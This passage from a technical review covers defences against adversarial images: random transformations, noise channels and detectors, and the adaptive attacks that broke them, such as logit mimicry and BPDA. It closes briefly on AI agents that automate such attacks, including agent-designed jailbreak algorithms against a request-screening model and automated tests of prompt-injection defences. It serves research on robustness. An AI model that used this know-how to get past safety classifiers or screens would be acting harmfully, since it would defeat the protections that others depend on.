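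Their version of BPDA was the weak point. They had trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used its gradients. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt the Barrage and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 16/255. Clean accuracy was 88.1%, and robust accuracy depended heavily on how the attacker computed the gradients:

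| Gradients used by the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small networks for most transformations | 52.3% |
| Every transformation treated as changing nothing | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, small networks elsewhere | 25.2% |

The small networks did worse than no imitation. Each output pixel depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the networks cannot imitate a crop, which moves pixels much farther, and one bad approximation in the chain can ruin the whole gradient. The networks were also trained on untransformed images, but in the attack they received images that earlier transformations had already altered.

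Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this kind they could, using only transformations with exact gradients and searching automatically for the best strengths. On Imagenette, an ordinary EOT attack reduced its accuracy only from 89.0% to 70.8%, but their own attack reduced it to 6.3%.

The difference came from how noisy the attacker's gradients were. For a smooth and convex problem, the error after T steps shrinks roughly as

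1/T + σ/√T

where σ measures how much the estimated gradient varies from draw to draw. Sitawarin and colleagues made σ smaller by averaging the logits over the draws before computing the loss, and by giving more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections. They also used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With only the momentum method, accuracy fell to 23%, and with only the other two changes it fell to 51%. Even the full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off.

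Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, was 85.5%. AutoAttack usually stops as soon as an image receives a wrong label, but against a random defence a single wrong label may be due to chance. High robust accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a random defence works.

The tuned defence did better on CIFAR-10, where it kept 29.9% accuracy at 8/255. Adding adversarial training raised this to 41.3%, but adversarial training alone reached 45.3%. Adversarial training alone also did better on Imagenette, with 37.1% accuracy compared with 8.7% for the combination.

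### Why training removes the protection

Defenders usually train the network on heavily transformed images so that it can still classify them. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defence by making the network more invariant to the transformations, meaning that they don't change its labels. A network that is invariant to every random transformation gives the same labels as it would with no defence, so it is just as vulnerable. The transformations can provide less protection as the network becomes more invariant.

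They prove this for a simple case in which each input is a single number from one of two classes. The classes follow normal distributions centred at −1 and +1 with standard deviation 1. The classifier uses the sign of the number, and an attacker can move each number by up to ε. The defender adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which at first shifts the inputs away from what the classifier expects. The defender then moves the classifier's threshold to match the shift, and finally takes a majority vote over many draws of the noise.

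Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correctly classified under attack. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give the first two columns below, and the product of those columns is the robust accuracy over all inputs.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct labels that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 82% | 69% |
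| Noise added | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Threshold moved to match | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Majority vote added | 84% | 82% | 69% |

The noise makes the labels that remain correct look more robust, but the steps that recover clean accuracy remove this gain. Robust accuracy over all inputs is never higher than without the defence. In this example, the apparent gain comes entirely from leaving out the inputs that the noise causes the classifier to get wrong. The tests by Xie and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues also left out images that the undefended network had misclassified, but they counted the errors caused by their transformations.

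The example has a single flat boundary, so it leaves out the curvature that lets a noise vote correct some images from minimum-distance attacks. It also can't show how a transformation such as JPEG compression might weaken a perturbation more than the picture. But Gao and colleagues found that robustness fell on real images when they trained networks further on the output of the defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) had reached a similar conclusion from broken defences, that randomness rarely helps unless the defence has a principled use for it. Gao notes in slides on the work that random transformations still make black-box attacks harder.

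### DRIFT

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, try to make randomness harder to average out. EOT works because the gradients through different random transformations share a direction. DRIFT places four small learned filters in front of an existing network and picks one at random for each classification. Each filter adds a small correction to the image. The training loss rewards correct labels and resistance to attacks on the network without filters, and two penalties push the gradients through different filters towards right angles.

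Guesmi and Shafique tested adaptive attacks on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, 40 PGD steps and five random draws per step. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell to 0% on all four networks. With the Barrage, it was between 5% and 7% on three of them and 11% on Inception-v3. DRIFT reached 60.2% on ResNet-v2, and its clean accuracy there was 84.7%. The two penalties seem to matter a great deal, since filters trained without them had 3.7% accuracy under an adaptive attack.

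The 60.2% accuracy is an overestimate even by the paper's own measurements. It comes from an attack combining BPDA with EOT, but the filters have exact gradients, so BPDA only replaces them with a less accurate approximation. EOT with the exact gradients reduced accuracy to 53.8%.

Five draws per step is also a small number. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 as typical and argues that a fair test needs enough draws to approximate the average well. On a vision transformer, Guesmi and Shafique measured 57.6% accuracy with 5 draws, 44.4% with 10 and 38.6% with 20, so the attack was still improving at the highest number they tried.

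If the choice of filter is the only source of randomness, the attacker doesn't need random draws. Five draws include about three of the four filters on average, whereas computing the gradient once through each filter gives the exact average in four computations. That attack should be at least as strong as the one with 20 draws.

The earlier formula for fooling several transformations at once also suggests that four filters can't offer much protection. If each has a flat boundary at the same distance and their gradients are unrelated, a perturbation that crosses all four boundaries needs to be only twice (√4 times) as long as one that crosses a single boundary. Roughly the same factor applies to the L-infinity norm. The ordinary ImageNet network that Roth and colleagues tested had 7.2% accuracy at 2/255, so doubling its distances to the boundary would leave about 7% at 4/255. DRIFT could reach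 54% only if its filters also moved the boundaries much farther away or the attacks missed many adversarial examples.

Guesmi and Shafique checked that DRIFT's gradients neither vanish nor explode and that they match the measured slope of the loss. This makes a simple form of gradient obfuscation unlikely, but a gradient can be correct for each random draw and still be too noisy for a short attack to use. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that a defence may still rely on obfuscated gradients after passing the five usual tests for them.

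DRIFT's designers produced all of these results. A stronger test would use the exact average over the four filters and run for far more than 40 steps. Sitawarin and colleagues needed over 1,000 steps to show how weak their own random defence was.

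## One comparison of many input perturbations

Researchers usually tested these defences on their own choice of networks and attacks, so it is hard to tell whether one transformation works better than another. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared six simple transformations under similar conditions. They found that the size of the change mattered more than its type. An attacker may therefore be able to defeat a defence without knowing which transformation it uses.

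### Every transformation as a noisy channel

In communication theory, a noisy channel takes in a signal and puts out a distorted copy. Dziedzic and Krishnan treat every input transformation as a channel C, so the defended classifier computes f(C(x)) instead of f(x). The channel's distortion is the average L2 distance between its input and its output:

δ = average of ‖C(x) − x‖

Three of the channels compress the image and always give the same output for the same input. Frequency compression describes the image as a sum of waves and discards the finest ones. Colour-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to a small number of levels, such as 16 for four bits. SVD (singular value decomposition) compression treats the image as a matrix, splits it into a sum of simple patterns and keeps the strongest. The other three channels add independent Gaussian, uniform or Laplace noise to every pixel value.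 Laplace noise contains more large values than Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation.

### Similar accuracy at similar distortion

Dziedzic and Krishnan first tested unaware attacks, using PGD on CIFAR-10 and Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet. They tuned both attacks to find adversarial images as close as possible to the originals, so even the PGD images should have had little overshoot. They then plotted accuracy on the attacked images against the distortion added by the defence, with one curve for each channel except Laplace noise.

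All the curves start at 0% accuracy, when the defender changes nothing, and peak at similar distortions. The best accuracy is about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Without an attack or a defence, the networks labelled 93.6% and 76.1% of the images correctly, so the best settings restored about nine in ten of the correct labels that the attacks had changed.

If each image had barely crossed a single flat boundary, one draw of noise would have returned at most half of them to their true class. The boundary must therefore curve around most of these images, or several boundaries must be nearby. Voting over several noisy copies helped further, as expected when most copies return to the true class. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a vote over 16 draws of uniform noise was a fairly strong defence, and 128 draws brought accuracy to within three percentage points of the undefended network's accuracy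 on clean images.

Different kinds of noise have similar effects, which is unsurprising because thousands of small pixel changes add up. The result for compression is more surprising, because compression removes particular details of the picture. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that frequency compression had no advantage over noise for photographs, although they had thought it might.

The similarity probably does not hold for strong distortions. Reducing CIFAR-10 images to two bits per colour gives an L2 distortion of about 5.3 if the pixel values are evenly spread, and clean accuracy was 87.4%. Uniform noise of up to 0.1 gives a smaller distortion, about 3.2, but clean accuracy was only 70.7%. Noise therefore lowers accuracy on ordinary images more than colour-depth reduction does, even when it distorts them less.

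### The recovery window

Accuracy peaks at an intermediate level of distortion because a weak channel leaves the adversarial label unchanged and a strong one distorts the image too much for the network to classify it correctly. Dziedzic and Krishnan call the range of distortion that restores the correct label the recovery window.

Dziedzic and Krishnan demonstrated this recovery window on one ImageNet photograph. They started from an adversarial version at a distance of 0.006 from the original, added Gaussian noise at several strengths and classified 100 noisy copies at each level. As the noise increased, the network first gave the adversarial label, then the correct one and finally other wrong labels. The range of noise that restored the correct label was fairly wide, but it shrank as they moved the adversarial image farther from the original, until no amount of noise worked. They report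 that people still could not see these larger perturbations. They also found a recovery window for recordings of heartbeats, where the defence worked at L2 distortions between about 0.7 and 1.6.

The upper end of the window depends mainly on how much distortion the original image can tolerate, which the attacker has little control over. The lower end depends on the overshoot. In the earlier flat-boundary example, the defender had to remove a larger share of the perturbation when the overshoot was larger. For noise near a curved boundary, the recession formula implies that the required standard deviation grows with the square root of the overshoot. By that estimate, raising the limit on uniform noise from 0.03 to 0.1 lets a vote correct images with about 11 times as much overshoot. But the same change lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.6% to 70.7%.

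A high-confidence attack on the undefended network may be enough to close the window, even if the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

### Guessing the defence

High-confidence attacks need larger perturbations, so Dziedzic and Krishnan also looked for a way to defeat the defences with smaller ones. In their "partially adaptive" setting, the attacker knows that the defender perturbs the input but not how. The attacker assumes one channel and uses the Carlini-Wagner attack to find a nearby image that fools the network after the image passes through that channel.

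They tested this on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the table below, each row gives the channel the attacker assumed, each column gives the channel the defender used, and the entries are accuracies in per cent.

| Attacker assumed | Frequency | Colour depth | SVD | Gaussian | Uniform | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.3 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| Frequency | 0.2 | 80.8 | 83.1 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
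| Colour depth | 3.9 | 0.7 | 43.6 | 47.3 | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| SVD | 2.0 | 48.0 | 0.8 | 46.5 | 62.9 | 65.8 |
| Gaussian | 4.5 | 48.7 | 44.8 | 51.5 | 61.8 | 60.2 |
| Uniform | 3.5 | 30.3 | 30.6 | 30.2 | 48.1 | 51.6 |
| Laplace | 3.1 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 23.8 | 39.2 | 46.7 |

The attack worked best overall when the attacker assumed that the defence added Laplace noise, leaving accuracies between 3.1% and 46.7%. Dziedzic and Krishnan write that this attack fully breaks the compression defences and leaves the random ones with at most about 23.8% accuracy. Their table contradicts this, since accuracy was over 23% for two compression defences and over 39% for uniform and Laplace noise. The attack still lowered the accuracy of every defence by at least 44 percentage points.

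Images made for a strong channel usually worked against a weaker one, but the reverse was much less common. Frequency compression was probably the mildest channel, since it reduced clean accuracy the least. Every attack defeated it, while images made for it did poorly against all the other channels. Among the three noise channels, attacks made for stronger noise also transferred better. The distances that Dziedzic and Krishnan report for an example photograph imply standard deviations of about 0.017 for the Gaussian noise in this test, 0.023 for the uniform noise and 0.024 for the Laplace noise.

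Another test, on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, gives a cleaner comparison because the same calculation puts the Gaussian and uniform noise at equal strength. For each of the six defences, attacks designed for Gaussian noise and attacks designed for uniform noise left accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. Strength can't explain all the results, however, because the Laplace noise was only about 6% stronger, yet the uniform-noise defence was 30% accurate on images made for Laplace noise and 59% accurate on images made for uniform noise. Images made for SVD compression transferred poorly, leaving at least 72% accuracy against every other defence except frequency compression.

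When the attacker guessed correctly, accuracy fell below 1% for the compression defences but stayed near 50% for the random ones. This is probably because Dziedzic and Krishnan limited the attacker to a single adaptive step. If the attacker checks each candidate against one draw of noise and keeps the nearest one that succeeds, that image will fool the network in only about half of the draws.

More computation removes this limit. In a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the attacker ran each candidate through uniform noise as many times as the defender would, and could drive accuracy under a many-draw vote to 0%. The attacker had guessed the right kind of noise, so the test doesn't show that more computation would defeat every defence the attacker guessed wrongly.

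### Two measures of instability

Small changes can restore the correct label only if the network's output changes quickly around an adversarial image. To measure this, Dziedzic and Krishnan use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. Let f be the network's confidence in one class and u the change that the channel makes to the image:

f(x + u) ≈ f(x) + uᵀ∇f(x) + ½ uᵀHu

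H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the image moves. If u has length δ, the increase in f is at most about

δM₁ + ½δ²M₂

where M₁ is the L2 norm of the gradient and M₂ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which gives the strongest upward curvature in any direction. Larger values mean that a small change can alter the prediction more.

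Dziedzic and Krishnan computed the gradient of the loss for each of the ten possible labels on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The label the network gave had the smallest gradient for 99% of the correctly labelled originals, but for only 1% of the Carlini-Wagner images at κ = 0. The largest Hessian eigenvalues were higher on adversarial images than on ordinary ones.

Later work supports the use of second derivatives. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) reports that the overall size of the Hessian can help separate PGD images from ordinary ones. Training also seems to affect the Hessian. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), a few extra rounds of training on DeepFool images strongly reduced its eigenvalues.

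However, an image can score high on both measures just because it is close to a boundary. Consider a linear classifier with two classes, where w is the gradient of one class's lead in logits and p is the probability of that class. The gradient of the loss for that class has length (1 − p)‖w‖, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is p(1 − p)‖w‖². Moving from an ordinary image with p = 0.99 to a tie with p = 0.5 makes the gradient about 50 times longer and the eigenvalue about 25 times larger, even though the boundary is flat. A higher M₂ is therefore weak evidence that the boundary curves around the image. A near-tie doesn't so easily explain why labels other than the two tied ones had smaller gradients.

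The bound also describes the worst possible change, but most channels are not designed to change the input in the worst direction. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the gradient term is typically about 55 times smaller than δM₁. The average effect of the second-order term depends on the mean of all 3,072 eigenvalues, so a single large one contributes little. The average curvature that Fawzi and colleagues measured is therefore a better guide to whether noise will restore a label.

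An attacker can also lower the gradient measure. When Dziedzic and Krishnan raised κ, the gradient for the adversarial label shrank and the network's confidence in that label rose. At κ = 10, this confidence could reach almost 100%.

### Larger models and attacks that maximise the loss

Dziedzic and Krishnan ran most of the comparison on small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and they examined fewer questions on ResNet-50, the largest network. The weakness of these defences against adaptive attacks extends to other designs, since Guesmi and Shafique found that JPEG compression failed on four networks, two of them vision transformers. The high recovery rates against attacks that don't account for the defence are less likely to carry over, because they depend on the attack stopping near the decision boundary.

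In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) measured how far random noise moved the internal representations of images in CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. At noise levels of 1/255 and 4/255, the representations of PGD images moved less than those of ordinary images. Only stronger noise moved the PGD representations more. They call the smaller movement under weaker noise "false stability" and attribute it to attacks that maximise the loss.

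Random noise of up to 4/255 did little to defend against these images, raising average accuracy over 16 datasets from 2.7% to 3.9% with an attack budget of 1/255. Combining the predictions for nine flipped and cropped versions of each image raised it to 33.3%, although the results varied considerably between runs. Both figures are for an attacker who did not know about the defence. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the type of change matters little, but none of their six channels move pixels to new positions as flips and crops do, so their finding may not apply to such transformations.

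### Noise during training

Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that perturbations give almost no protection against adaptive attacks unless the network was trained with those perturbations. Frequency compression at test time gave accuracy of up to 50% against a non-adaptive attack with an L2 norm of 0.4, but an adaptive attack reduced this to 0%.

A network can tolerate much stronger noise if it is trained with that noise. In one experiment, Dziedzic and Krishnan added Gaussian noise to the network's weights instead of the image. When they added it only at test time, a standard deviation of 0.01 did not improve robustness, and 0.02 reduced accuracy to chance. A network trained with the noise could still classify images at 0.07 and was more robust, though its accuracy on clean images was lower.

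Dziedzic and Krishnan got their best results from RobustNet, an existing design that adds noise before every convolutional layer during both training and use. When the attacker averaged gradients over ten noise draws, RobustNet's accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower than under ordinary PGD, and further draws reduced it little more. They take this as evidence that the randomness still hides useful gradients from the attacker. RobustNet's measured accuracy may therefore overstate its true robustness.

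Training on noisy images can also make the network itself more robust by moving its boundaries away from the images. If training reduces the share of mislabelled noisy copies of an image from 16% to 1%, the flat-boundary formula that Ford and colleagues tested implies that the attacker needs a perturbation more than twice as long.

This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that training removes the protection provided by random transformations, because the network can become harder to attack while the randomness at test time adds less and less protection. Randomized smoothing also trains on noise, but it uses a vote over noisy copies of the input to guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label.

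## Detecting attacks by how predictions change under small alterations

A detector runs the network on the input and on one or more altered copies, and rejects the input if the predictions differ too much. This is easier than classifying altered images, which requires keeping the alteration within the recovery window, because the copies need not receive the correct label. The alteration only has to change the network's output more for attacked images than for ordinary ones. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers built three well-known detectors on this idea, and attackers who knew how the detectors worked defeated all three.

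A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it rejects. Even a low false positive rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector with a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5% will reject about 60 inputs for every attack it catches. With a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, it will still reject about 11.

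### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) compare the network's predictions before and after simplifying the image. They use three simplifications, which they call squeezers. The first reduces the number of colour levels, the second (median smoothing) replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, and the third averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

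If p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x and s(x) is the squeezed image, the score is

‖p(x) − p(s(x))‖₁

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's class probabilities for the original image and for the squeezed one. This is twice the amount of probability that moves between classes, so it lies between 0 and 2. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the ordinary images in a training set exceed it. Setting the threshold needs no adversarial examples, although they chose the combination of squeezers by testing it on attacks.

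Comparing the network's predictions for the original and altered images makes some simple attacks harder. If a defender only rounded each pixel to black or white, an attacker could submit an image that looks uniformly grey, with pixel values of 0.49 and 0.51 arranged so that rounding produces any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. The detector should reject this image because the network's predictions for the grey and black-and-white versions differ.

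The threshold on MNIST was 0.0029, so a shift of 0.15% of the probability was enough for rejection. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.14, which requires 57% of the probability to move. An adversarial image exactly on the boundary, with 50% for the true class and 50% for the wrong one, would score only 1.0 even if squeezing moved all the probability to the true class, so the CIFAR-10 detector would miss it. Xu and colleagues adjusted their attacks to produce confident wrong labels where they could, since a defender can easily reject low-confidence predictions.

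The table shows detection rates for unaware attacks that succeeded against the undefended network. The targeted attacks aimed for the class numbered one higher than the true class.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 100% | 100% | 91.5% |
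| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 100% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| All attacks, including others | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The false positive rates were 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the two gradient-sign attacks did better on colour images because their perturbations were larger. Size can't be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-10 the detector missed many more of the iterative attack's images than of the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack's, even though the iterative attack's perturbations were smaller on average in both the L2 norm (0.37 against 0.45) and the L-infinity norm (0.008 against 0.012). Overshoot may matter more, since the iterative attack can keep raising the loss after the image has crossed the boundary.

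Xu and colleagues also tested a newer version of the detector on MNIST against an adaptive attack. Another group had defeated an earlier version with this attack, which adds the detector's score to the Carlini-Wagner objective to find a wrong label that survives squeezing. Against the newer version, it succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted and on 24% when the target was the least likely class. Many of the perturbations were visible. When Xu and colleagues clipped them to 0.3 per pixel, the success rates fell to 1% and 0%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because clipping can spoil a perturbation that was not optimized for that limit.

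Making the black-and-white cutoff random reduced the unclipped attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who designed the image to work under three possible cutoffs raised the rate to 47%, though with larger perturbations. This approach also recovered much of the attacker's lost success against random resizing.

Yu and colleagues later ran a stronger test on ImageNet, using an attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and BPDA for squeezers without useful gradients. Even with a threshold that rejected 20% of ordinary images, feature squeezing detected at most 0.3% of the attacked ones. Squeezing therefore tended to change the model's predictions less on attacked images than on ordinary ones. The budget was large enough to visibly distort many images, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work against much smaller perturbations.

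### The log-odds test

Adding noise to an adversarial image made with PGD tends to raise the probability of the true class. Roth and colleagues' detector checks for this rise, so it can work even when the predicted label doesn't change.

Let y be the label that the network gives to image x, let c be another class, and write ℓ for the logits. The log-odds of c against y are ℓ_c(x) − ℓ_y(x), which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The detector adds random noise η many times and computes the average shift:

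shift = average of [ℓ_c(x + η) − ℓ_y(x + η)] − [ℓ_c(x) − ℓ_y(x)]

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so Roth and colleagues standardise the shift for each pair by subtracting the average shift of ordinary training images and dividing by the standard deviation. If ordinary cat images shift towards "dog" by 0.3 on average with a standard deviation of 0.4, a shift of 2.3 gives a standardised score of 5. The detector rejects an image if any of its scores exceeds the threshold for that pair of classes.

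The class with the largest excess also serves as a guess at the true label. Roth and colleagues corrected labels more accurately with a small classifier trained on the scores of ordinary and attacked images.

They explain the shift with the adversarial cone, a narrow region of wrong predictions surrounded by the region of the true class. Adding noise η to an adversarial image x + r gives the same result as adding the perturbation r to a noisy copy of the original, x + η. If the attacker has fitted r closely to x, r should work less well on x + η, and the true class should regain part of its score. An ordinary image contains no fitted perturbation, so noise should not move its prediction consistently towards any one class.

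On the largest of three CIFAR-10 networks, the test detected 99.1% of PGD images at 8/255, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. With the correction, accuracy on attacked images rose from 2.6% to 92.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 96.2% to 96.0%. On five ImageNet networks, the test detected at least 99.6% of attacked images at 2/255, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. The method also worked fairly well against Carlini-Wagner attacks, which the correcting classifier had not seen in training. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, it detected 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner images and labelled 77.9% of them correctly, although the false positive rate rose to 4.8%.

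None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. Roth and colleagues also tested one that was, running PGD on the loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of each image, with the same noise the detector uses. On the largest network, the detection rate fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives, and accuracy on attacked images fell to 56.0%. They still claimed that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector".

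### Stable under noise but close to a boundary

Yu and colleagues' detector requires the prediction for an image to be stable under noise. An attacker can meet this condition by pushing the image deep into the wrong class, so the detector also requires that a gradient-based attack be able to change the label in a few steps. An image deep inside a class should need more steps.

The detector makes three measurements:

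- the change in the class probabilities after adding Gaussian noise
- the number of gradient steps needed to reach a randomly chosen class
- the number of gradient steps needed to reach any other class

The detector rejects the image if any of these measurements is above its threshold. To count the steps, the defender must attack every input again, which takes about five seconds for an ordinary ImageNet photograph.

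The two conditions are compatible, since ordinary images of the wrong class meet both. Meeting both still seemed hard for an attacker because each adjustment that helped with one appeared to hurt the other. Moving an image away from the boundary makes it more stable under noise but increases the number of steps. The detector works only if no image within the attacker's budget meets both conditions, or if the attacker can't find one that does.

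Yu and colleagues tested this with an attack that minimised four losses at once. One made the network give the wrong label, another kept the prediction stable under noise, and the other two were meant to bring the image within one gradient step of a boundary. The results depended on the attack's learning rate, which controls the size of its steps. For the PGD version on ImageNet, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the share of images detected by the noise condition alone from 59% to 7%, but increased the share detected by the targeted step count from 21% to 72%.

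In the worst case, the combined detector caught only 49% of attacked ImageNet images at a false positive rate of 20%, but feature squeezing had detected almost none under similar conditions. If the defender allowed only 10% false positives, the combined detector's worst-case detection rate fell to 26%. The corresponding rates on CIFAR-10 were 37% and 19%. Yu and colleagues said that both of their assumptions fit CIFAR-10 poorly and advised against using the detector there.

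### Copying the logits of ordinary images

Roth and colleagues' adaptive attack made the wrong label survive noise, but the detector doesn't check whether the label survives. It checks how the logits change. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, attacked the logits directly. For each class, they averaged the logits of ordinary images that the network assigned to it, once without noise (h) and once with noise (h′). They then looked for a perturbed image x′ that minimised

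0.25 · ‖ℓ(x′) − h‖ + 0.75 · ‖ℓ(x′ + η) − h′‖

for the class they wanted the network to output. They call this the logit mimicry attack.

Hosseini and colleagues also built a more flexible detector, a small neural network that receives the logits with and without noise and learns to recognise attacked images. These are the detection rates on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 5% false positives and one of the four noise strengths they tried:

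| Attack | Log-odds test | Neural-network detector |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence Carlini-Wagner loss | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same, averaged over noisy copies | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Both detectors rejected fewer mimicry images than ordinary ones. The attacker aims for the average logits of a class, and real photographs vary around that average, so the attacked images can look more typical than real ones.

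Hosseini and colleagues then trained a detector on mimicry images, and it caught 62.7% of them. An attacker who included this detector in the attack's loss reduced the detection rate to 1.7%. The researchers next alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it for 25 rounds. The final version detected 83.1% of ordinary mimicry images but only 2.9% of images made to evade it.

The attack also removed the cone. Adding noise to mimicry images never made the true class the most probable on average, and the images were nearly as stable as ordinary ones. The cone therefore depends at least partly on how the attacker searches for the perturbation. This limits what one can conclude from earlier measurements of the regions around adversarial images, which mostly used standard attacks.

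### Why the adaptive tests had missed this

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including the log-odds test and the two-condition detector. Nearly all had already been tested against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen. Twelve of the thirteen research groups replied and agreed that the new results were accurate.

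Their analysis of the log-odds test rewrites the shift as the current label's lead over class c without noise, minus its average lead with noise. A large shift can therefore arise when noise reverses a small lead or when it reduces a large lead without eliminating it. Suppose that noise reduces an ordinary image's lead from 10 to 9, a shift of 1. A minimum-distance attack might leave a lead of 0.5, which noise turns into a deficit of 4, a shift of 4.5. A PGD image's lead might fall from 40 to 25, a shift of 15 that still leaves its label well ahead.

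This explains why averaging PGD over noise had worked poorly. Averaging made the wrong label more stable, but PGD kept increasing the network's confidence, and the detector could reject the image because the network was too confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image from another class and made the attacked image copy its logits. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the log-odds test detected only 17% of the images with one noise source and 10% with ten. When they averaged the new objective over noise, detection fell to 0%. Roth and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 71.4% for the same budget.

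To attack the two-condition detector, Tramèr and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD to make a high-confidence adversarial image, then searched the straight line between it and the original. If an image on the line was stable under noise but too many steps from a boundary, they moved closer to the boundary. If it was close enough but unstable, they moved farther past the boundary. If neither condition held, they started again with a new adversarial image. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector rejected none of the attacked images.

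Images that met both conditions therefore existed within the original budget. Yu and colleagues' attack missed many of them, probably because four losses are hard to minimise together. The losses conflicted during the search, and Yu and colleagues took this as evidence that the conditions themselves conflicted.

Tramèr and colleagues also found a weakness in the step count. Yu and colleagues' version of PGD used the gradient itself rather than its sign, so the steps were tiny wherever the gradient was small. For a confident prediction, the gradient of the loss can have a length of 0.00001 or less, so the number of steps depended heavily on confidence as well as distance to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better if it had used the sign.

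A rough calculation suggests that an attacker would still have had room to evade the detector. Yu and colleagues report that their ImageNet network tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the boundary is flat, an image 0.3 past it would keep its wrong label in 99.9% of noise draws. A sign step of 1/255 per pixel value has an L2 norm of about 1.5 and, if the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, moves the image about 1.2 towards the boundary. An image between 0.3 and 1.2 past the boundary would therefore be stable under the noise and one step from the boundary. This calculation considers only the nearest boundary, while the detector also counts the steps to a random class, which may be harder to keep low.

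Tramèr and colleagues attribute both failures to the designers' assumption that all adversarial examples resemble those from standard attacks, which are either unusually close to a boundary or classified with unusually high confidence. An attacker can instead choose an image with ordinary distance and confidence. OptMargin had already defeated majority voting this way by moving images slightly further past the boundary. However, the logit-copying attack may be less effective on adversarially trained networks, because it is harder to give an image the logits of another class. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the log-odds test would work on such a network.

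### Can software find these attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely, and it could not be applied directly to detectors. They also argued informally that for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but remains weak against others.

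AI agents can now do part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. They counted an attack as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. The first two rows below come from the March 2025 version of the paper, and the other two from the final version, published later that year.

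| Agent | Course exercises | Published defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

In the March version, no model broke any of the 16 published defences that used an old version of the TensorFlow library. The main reason seems to be that the models struggled with the outdated code, so the scores partly measure skill with old research code. Models have improved considerably since 2025, and current agents would probably do better.

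Later work examines language models. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Against one model built to screen requests, the best new algorithm had a success rate of up to 80% on a set of dangerous requests, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. The agents did significantly worse without access to the earlier methods. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports an automated adaptive test of ten defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Some still gave protection, especially those that rely on the design of the system around the model.

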